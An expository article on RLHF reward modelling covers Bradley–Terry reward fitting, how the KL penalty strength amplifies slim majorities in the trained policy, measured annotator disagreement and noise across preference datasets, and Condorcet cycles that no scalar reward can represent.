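# Can one reward scale represent many annotators? Scalar reward learning and its multi-objective alternatives

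## From pairwise comparisons to a single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. In pretraining, a model learns to continue existing text, which gives it no special tendency to be helpful or honest. Developers therefore collect several responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. Most versions of RLHF use a second network, the reward model, which assigns each response a single number called a scalar reward, with higher meaning better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the approach back to revealed preference theory, a branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose, and credits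 a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising the form now in use.

The annotators who judge responses do not all want the same thing. One may favour frankness where another favours tact, and both sets of judgements go into the same number for each response. How developers produce and use that number largely determines whether it can represent all the annotators and, if it cannot, what should replace it. A single prompt is enough to show the whole procedure.

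### Ranking responses and fitting the reward

Suppose a user tells a language model that their father has asked for a loan he probably cannot repay, and asks what to do. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, known as a policy. Sampling from the policy four times might give four different responses. Response A advises lending only what the user could afford to lose. B advises a polite refusal. C lists questions to ask the father before deciding. D says that family comes first and that the user should lend the whole sum.

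An annotator reads all four responses and ranks them, say in the order C, A, B, D. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this one gives six comparisons: C over A, C over B, C over D, A over B, A over D and B over D. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such rankings to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave up to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training step.

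Turning comparisons into numbers takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. The Plackett–Luce model generalises this to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. With only two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry (*Steered Not Stirred*, 2026).

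Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, training adds a penalty of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and adjusts the network to make the total small. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far higher, and grows steadily when the order is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

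If 80% of annotators prefer C to B, and g is C's reward minus B's, the average penalty is −0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g). Its slope is σ(g) − 0.8, which is zero when σ(g) = 0.8, so the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At that gap the average penalty is 0.50. With no gap it would be 0.69, and with an overconfident gap of 3 it would be 0.65, because the votes for B would then incur a large penalty. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

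The 80% is a share of pooled votes that doesn't record who cast them, so two very different groups of annotators would produce the same 1.39. In one, four people in five firmly favour C and the rest firmly favour B. In the other, each person picks C four times in five. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions a developer must accept to read the score as a fact about the responses: each response has one true utility, each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and the differences between biases are independent draws from a logistic distribution. An annotator who always sides against lending to relatives breaks the independence assumption, because that person's bias on one prompt predicts their bias on the next. Sun and colleagues also note that the same formula can come from a fixed score and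 a random choice, so a good fit does not show which explanation is true.

### Training the policy on the reward

The last stage changes the language model itself. Developers start from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They then look for a new policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the goal for a prompt x is to maximise

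E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and rises as they part. The penalty has a practical purpose: a reward model is an imperfect proxy, and without the penalty, Casper and colleagues report, language models in this kind of training often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well.

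This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. Everything collapses to (1/β) log Z(x) minus (1/β) times the divergence between π and π*, and a divergence is smallest, namely zero, when the two are the same. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, the new policy produces them in the ratio exp(β × gap).

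So β determines how strongly the reward shifts the policy, and this effect is easy to underestimate. The table shows the probability of the preferred response after training, for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Annotators preferring it | Fitted reward gap | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
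| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the policy produces each answer in proportion to its share of the vote. At β = 50, it almost always produces the winner of a vote that was very nearly tied, so nearly half the annotators almost never see the answer they preferred. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model had produced B nine times as often as C, the 80% majority for C would raise C's probability only to 31% at β = 1.

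The value 50 is plausible. Ouyang and colleagues set the weight on the penalty to 0.02, which corresponds to 50 in the table. Many papers call this weight β, the inverse of what β means here. A real training run may not reach the exact solution, since the network uses the same parameters for all prompts and training stops at some point. But training still pushes the policy in the same direction, and Halpern and colleagues conclude that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

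Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes three algorithms for this last stage. Proximal policy optimisation, which InstructGPT used, improves the policy in small, bounded steps. Group relative policy optimisation compares each response's reward with the average for a batch of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It still has an implicit scalar reward, because rearranging the solution above gives r = (1/β) log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π*/π_ref is the ratio of new to reference probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes commercial RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. According to Song, language models also increasingly judge responses in place of human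 annotators.

### Two senses of "linear"

Critics often call this kind of reward linear, and the word covers two separate ideas.

One assumption is that all responses to a prompt can be ranked on a single scale. A scalar reward gives each response a score, and the differences between scores determine every predicted preference. If C scores about 1.39 above A and A scores about 1.39 above B, then C must score about 2.77 above B, and the model predicts that 94% of annotators prefer C to B, regardless of what they actually chose. The order must also be consistent: if C ranks above A and A ranks above B, B cannot rank above C.

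The other idea is to compute the position from features, the long list of numbers into which a language model converts the prompt and response. The reward model's final layer takes a weighted sum of them. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single value. Sun and colleagues credit a 1973 paper by Springall with writing Bradley–Terry scores as a weighted sum of known attributes, such as a team's composition. Reward models need to compute scores from features because comparisons are so sparse. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots drew on more than 1.7 million votes, whereas a response in a training set typically appears in one comparison. The reward model also has to score new responses that nobody has compared.

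Using a weighted sum and producing a single score are separate choices. Developers can replace the weighted sum with a more elaborate function, or train the features along with the weights, and the model will still output one number. A network could also compute two different weighted sums of the same features and report both, which would be linear but would not put the responses in a single order. Changing the function or the features may therefore fix problems caused by the weighted sum, but it can't fix problems caused by using a single scale as long as the output is one number.

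### What "capturing preferences" can mean

Whether a reward captures people's preferences depends on what job it has to do, and there are at least four candidates.

The most modest task for a reward model is predicting annotators' votes. If it does this well, then when it predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer C to B, about 80% do. The model is trained to do exactly this. A cruder test is how often it picks the response the annotator preferred. When Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models picked correctly 72.4% of the time for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

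Sun and colleagues argue that later training only needs a reward that ranks responses correctly, so any rescaling that preserves the order works equally well, and they propose ordinary classifiers as a substitute for Bradley–Terry. A correct ranking is enough if the system simply returns the top-scoring response of several, but not for the penalised objective above, where the size of the gap between rewards determines the response probabilities. When annotators disagree, a correct ranking also requires a rule for deciding which response is better. One such rule favours the response that a majority prefers, while the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their average share of votes against the other candidates.

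Maximising average welfare requires more information, because it also depends on how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose the 80% who prefer C gain one unit of satisfaction from getting it rather than B, and the other 20% lose ten. C wins the vote, but B is better on average, by 2.0 to 0.8. Casper and colleagues make the same point with an evaluator who values one kind of action at 1 every time and another at 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The first kind wins most comparisons, even though the second has the higher average value. More data of the same kind will not fix this. Halpern and colleagues show that, with the logistic curve or any other curve that is not a straight line, two populations can produce identical vote shares but differ in average welfare, even when there are only two responses to choose from.

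The most demanding task is to treat each group fairly. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, a rule that multiplies the two halves' utilities, prefers the first response because its product is 4 and the second's is 3. One comparison from each annotator is not enough to apply this rule, because the vote splits 50–50 both when the population is indifferent between two responses and when it is bitterly and evenly divided over them.

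We can treat each group's reward as a separate objective. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates. In the example, neither response dominates the other, so choosing between them means deciding which group's loss of reward to accept.

### The case against a single reward function

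Casper and colleagues argue that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." They class this as a fundamental problem, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF, though they acknowledge that the category's boundary is not sharp. The standard formulation assumes one human with one reward function, plus random noise. Developers then apply it to judgements from many people, who often disagree, and it can only treat their disagreement as noise. Casper and colleagues write that, as a result, "the majority wins", possibly at the expense of under-represented groups.

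The strength of this claim depends on which of the four jobs it is about. It is too sweeping as a claim about predicting pooled votes, since a scalar reward can match any split between two responses exactly. The claim is hard to dispute when applied to groups, because annotators' identities are discarded before the reward is fitted, and optimizing strongly for that reward can then turn a slim majority into near-unanimous output. InstructGPT's developers conceded much of this a year earlier. They described their model as aligned to a particular set of contractors and researchers, and thought it impossible to train a system "that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once". To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one person, so their data could seldom show where annotators disagreed.

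Scalar rewards remain in common use despite this objection. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF pipelines as typically relying on a scalar reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) observes that even newer judges, which write a critique or work through a list of criteria, end by producing a scalar score. Jia and colleagues criticize the single score, and their own system compares responses criterion by criterion and lets people inspect each verdict. To train a policy, however, it combines the verdicts into a weighted average, which gives one number per response.

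## How much annotators disagree, and how much of it is error

Early RLHF projects measured disagreement by checking how often two people chose the same response from a pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, and found that they did 72.6% of the time. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI screened its contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Screening alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure, because a separate group of unscreened OpenAI contractors agreed 77.3% of the time.

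Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 73% is less than halfway from chance to full agreement. Annotators could reach that rate by splitting about 84 to 16 on every pair, or by being unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

Measured disagreement also depends on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one annotator saw a tie and the other did not. Forcing annotators to choose turns some of those ties into disagreements, while Anthropic's project discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference.

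Agreement also depends on the task and the question annotators are asked. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgements per pair and found average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the researchers asked about each separately. The single question had evidently mixed two judgements, but some of the disagreement may still have been real rather than error, since people can agree on which response is safer and disagree on how much safety should count.

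### What annotators disagree about

Most public datasets either collected one label per comparison or released only a combined verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) obtained the individual labels for two exceptions, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five). It counted annotators as disagreeing if they preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

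To find out why, the researchers read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
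| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers errors in the responses. Annotators may fail to notice a false statement, which is a mistake, or they may forgive a small one, which is a judgement, so 14% and 24% are not rates of annotator error.

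Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read a vague prompt influencing more than 75% of cases. Their method only partly supports this, because a researcher can see that one response has 356 words and the other 53, but cannot tell whether length decided either annotator's vote or whether the same annotator would vote the same way a week later.

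The team also tested whether reward models are less confident on pairs that annotators dispute. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher in unseen pairs. A model trained on MultiPref's majority verdicts averaged 0.786 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority and 0.798 on disputed pairs. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.669 and 0.663, which are still nearly equal. With HelpSteer2, the average was slightly lower on disputed pairs, at 0.678 against 0.718.

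A prediction of 0.66 is reasonable enough for a pair that splits three to one, but the predictions were hardly any higher for pairs on which annotators agreed. A scalar reward can in principle match either kind of vote, but on new pairs the network has to predict from the text alone which ones will divide people, and these networks largely failed to do so. The groups were small, with 127 agreed and 178 disputed pairs in MultiPref, but *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a different reward model. Three annotators estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with those estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several.

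### Who is asked, and what they are shown

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how often their own annotators disagreed, but a broader group might disagree about different things. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on personal or controversial subjects, which the researchers had encouraged. In each conversation, participants rated up to four opening responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made a response good.

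Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they differed much more on whether alignment with values was important. The ranking of models also changed with the group. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others. This is weaker evidence of conflicting tastes than it looks, because chance alone would give 25%, and even people with identical tastes could choose the best model less than half the time, since a good model sometimes writes a worse response than its rivals.

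Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted even when their prompts were on the same topic. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" But participants wrote their own prompts, so they seldom judged the same responses.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a survey that removed this difficulty. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and gave each prompt four responses. They curated three by hand, one balanced and two representing opposite ends of a known value dimension. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the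 prompts in a local language and picked a favourite response to each.

The main analysis used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged each person's scores. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of its people in each of the four corners.

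Some of that spread is noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person made only about seven choices per dimension. With so few choices, even the averages of people choosing at random among the three curated responses would vary around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The models varied much less. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, all the models scored almost exclusively in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Their scores matched those of 41% of people, meaning those who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. This figure describes people's average positions, and does not mean that the models would give people their preferred answer 41% of the time. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese,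 and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

This uniformity affects the training data because developers usually generate candidate responses by sampling independently from one model several times. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, annotators' choices cannot show that some of them would prefer a religious answer. On the survey's prompts, only 15% of four-response sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help.

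Negatively correlated sampling makes a candidate less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether this made the preferences easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always favoured a particular value, and trained models on its choices. With independently sampled candidates, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals little more often than chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the candidates limit what models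 can learn from training. It does not show how real people would vote, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. Varied candidates may also misrepresent people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that producing many different answers does not guarantee coverage of the views people hold.

The team used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, a separate group from the 15,000 survey participants. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. An agreement rate from this dataset would not be comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, because agreement depends partly on how far apart the responses are, and the researchers chose candidate responses to bring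 out differences.

### Separating noise from difference

None of this establishes how much disagreement would remain if annotators judged the same pairs again. In the earlier example, response C gets 80% of the vote against B in two populations. People in the first have firm preferences, while each person in the second wavers, choosing C 80% of the time. Two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time in either population (0.8² + 0.2²). But if each person judges the pair twice, people in the first population always repeat their choice, while those in the second repeat it only 68% of the time.

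More annotators on the same pair would measure the 80–20 split more precisely but would not show which population produced it. To find that out, researchers need the same people to judge the pair repeatedly or to judge many related prompts. If those who favour the religious answer to one prompt also favour religious answers to others, their votes are not random. Community Alignment allows this kind of check because its median annotator made 67 comparisons.

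Measuring an annotator's consistency also requires the same person to repeat the judgment. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of human inconsistency, but different annotators saw the two orderings of each pair, so its figures combine inconsistency within annotators with disagreement between them. Majority preferences can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when every annotator is consistent.

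Studies rarely ask annotators to repeat the same preference judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own queries, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These people agreed with themselves about as often as annotators in other studies agreed with one another. However, the sample is tiny and the tasks differ, so the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others would not give a meaningful estimate of real disagreement.

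*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a different pattern when annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators seem to have had fairly stable standards that differed from person to person. However, similarity is not preference, and one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

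In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that noise contributes to disagreement. They argue that researchers should check whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The team compared pairs of ratings in PRISM that the same person had given to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

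The researchers examined 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, and four a problem with the task, such as careless reading. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent cases, and about 80% of the original 683 pairs stayed within the 15-point limit.

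Ghafouri and colleagues' finding about harm is more worrying, because it suggests that the noise does not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may create part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, and the filter could remove people with a more permissive view along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

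Repeating a question also doesn't reveal when annotators understand it differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass a consistency test. Their disagreement may disappear with clearer instructions, or it may be a real difference in what they want from an assistant. Asking annotators to explain their answers can help distinguish the two. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators gave exactly the same answer on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they had corrected errors and marked the cases where different answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators who disagreed on whether a post was hateful or merely offensive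 had highlighted about as many of the same words as annotators who agreed, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of these disagreements.

One statistical approach gives each annotator a reliability parameter, so that an erratic person's votes have less effect on the fitted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, notes that this reduces all variation between annotators to a single number that is the same in every context. The parameter can represent an annotator who is careless everywhere, but not a careful one with unusual views about religion.

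Developers can also improve the labels themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators guidelines for each comparison raised it to 72.1, and also letting them use search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. This last protocol required annotators to check facts and test code, so at least some ordinary labels must contain avoidable mistakes.

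On a benchmark of real human preferences, the team's earlier reward model of the same size picked the preferred response 62.2% of the time, and the new one 77.3%. These scores measure how often a model agrees with people, but they also put an upper limit on how much people disagreed with each other. Without information about who is voting, a model can do no better, on average, than always picking the majority's choice. So if the test pairs were new to the model, the majority's share of the vote must have averaged roughly 77% or more.

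Cleaning became riskier when the same project extended its curation to millions of comparisons, because the team kept many labels only if they matched the predictions of a reward model trained on human-checked data. Reversing the discarded labels and training on them improved benchmark scores further, which suggests that many were mistakes. But the benchmarks accept only one right answer per pair, and this kind of filter discards any label that disagrees with the model, whether it was a careless click or a considered minority opinion.

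## When pooled preferences cannot be placed on one scale

A scalar reward can fail to represent the annotators even if every label records a considered opinion. As few as three people, each with a perfectly consistent ranking, can have a collective preference that no single ranking expresses.

### A cycle among three annotators

Three of the responses to the user whose father wants a loan are A (lend only what you can spare), B (refuse politely) and C (ask questions first). One annotator wants a direct answer and wants the father to get help, so she ranks them A, B, C. Another puts the user's savings first and ranks them B, C, A. A third thinks the user should work it out alone and that a small loan is the next best option, so the ranking is C, A, B.

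Suppose that, of three annotators, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

A Bradley–Terry reward matches a two-thirds share with a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. So A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, for a total of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so no set of rewards can fit all three shares.

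Training therefore gives all three responses equal rewards, which is the best available fit. Starting from equality, slightly raising A's reward improves the prediction for A against B, which is too low by a sixth, and worsens the prediction for A against C, which is too high by a sixth. The two effects cancel, and the same is true for B and C. Because the penalty is a convex function of the rewards, equal rewards minimize it. A more general result from Halpern and colleagues gives the same answer. An unrestricted fit orders responses by their average share of the vote, known as the Borda score, and here all three scores are equal.

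The fitted model predicts an even split on every pair. Its average penalty is ln 2, about 0.693, whereas a predictor that knew the true shares would average 0.637. The difference is only about 0.057 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms), but the model has captured none of the information in the votes. It scores the three responses as if everyone liked them equally, and training a policy on those scores leaves the reference policy's proportions unchanged. If the reference model wrote A nine times as often as C, the trained model will too, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer C.

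According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers make the mismatch worse by replacing the vote shares with the majority's choice before they fit the reward. Every pair in the cycle then looks unanimous. Equal rewards are still the best fit, but the avoidable penalty rises from 0.057 to 0.693.

Even if each annotator ranks three responses consistently, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three vote shares add up to at most two, and the smallest majority cannot exceed two-thirds.

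### When a ranking exists but the percentages don't fit

A reward can also agree with every majority but fail to reproduce the vote shares. Suppose five annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, so there is no cycle.

A 60% share requires a reward gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. If A is 0.41 above B and B is 0.41 above C, A is 0.81 above C, and the model predicts that 69% prefer A to C, but the actual share is 60%. The best fit sets both gaps to about 0.27 and predicts 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C. All three predictions are slightly off, which adds about 0.002 nats of loss per comparison, a twenty-fifth of what the cycle adds.

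Bradley–Terry uses a logistic function to turn a gap into a probability. Another curve could repair some failures of this kind, but not this one, because any strictly increasing curve that depends only on the gap must give the larger gap between A and C a higher probability than either of the smaller gaps.

The 60–60–60 case does no harm if a system only returns the top-scoring response, but errors in the gaps between scores carry through to a policy trained on them. In a true cycle, there is no correct order in which to rank the responses.

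### Exactly when a ranking exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward represents them if it scores one response higher than another exactly when a majority prefers the first. The theorem assumes that no pair is exactly tied, but it assumes nothing about the logistic curve or the size of the gaps, so it covers every scalar reward.

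A cycle rules out a scalar reward because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. To show that scores exist when there are no cycles, we first line up the responses so that each beats the next. This is always possible by adding them one at a time, placing each new response just before the first one in the line that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Without cycles, each response must also beat everything further down the line, because a later response that beat an earlier one would complete a cycle. Assigning rewards in descending order along the line then gives the required scores.

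Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, so checking every set of three responses is enough to detect any cycle.

The theorem establishes only that a suitable reward exists. Bradley–Terry training may not find it, because it ranks responses by Borda score rather than by majority contests. Liu and colleagues distinguish their result from Arrow's theorem, which concerns the conditions any rule for combining rankings can meet. They also study training directly on pairwise preferences, which can represent cycles.

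### The chance of a cycle

Liu and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost inevitable. They prove that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This bound approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The simplest version of the proof assumes that each annotator independently draws one of the n! possible rankings, all equally likely.

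Under that assumption, three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle in any given triple is 1 in 18. A thousand responses can be split into 333 separate triples, which are independent under this model. The chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)³³³, or about five in a billion, so at least one cycle is almost certain.

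For ten annotators the theorem gives no usable number. The proof for five or more shows that suitable constants exist but doesn't compute them. A second version of the theorem has an explicit formula, and for ten annotators it guarantees only a probability of about 0.0006%. That reflects a loose proof and not a real scarcity of cycles. Counting the cases directly, ten annotators with random rankings produce a strict cycle on a given triple 1.18% of the time, and running the same argument over 333 triples gives a probability of at least 98%. (The rate per triple is lower than for three annotators because an even number of people can tie. With odd numbers it climbs from 5.6% towards 8.8% as more people vote.)

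Nobody thinks that all rankings of a thousand responses are equally likely, and the second version of the theorem relaxes this. Annotators rank as in the Plackett–Luce model, choosing each next-best response with probability proportional to a positive weight. If the largest weight is B and the smallest A, the bound for three annotators, or for five or more, is

1 − (1 − (A²/6B²)^m)^⌊n/3⌋,

where m is the number of annotators and ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of separate triples. It still tends to one as n grows, but the guarantee for a realistic n weakens quickly. With three annotators, 1,000 responses and a best response only twice the weight of the worst, the formula guarantees a probability of 2.4%. If the best has ten times the weight, it guarantees about one or two in a million.

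This model undercuts the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw from it, that reward-based methods cannot fully align a model with human preferences. When people build rankings this way, the chance that a randomly chosen person ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln λ as the reward, so a scalar reward exactly represents the population's pairwise preferences. If the weights all differ, the population's majorities contain no cycles. The cycles come from sampling, because a panel of three or ten people reverses some close contests by chance, and 1,000 responses produce many close contests. If the weights are all equal, the whole population is split 50–50 on every pair, and the panel's majorities are due entirely to chance. A reward model should smooth away cycles that come from sampling.

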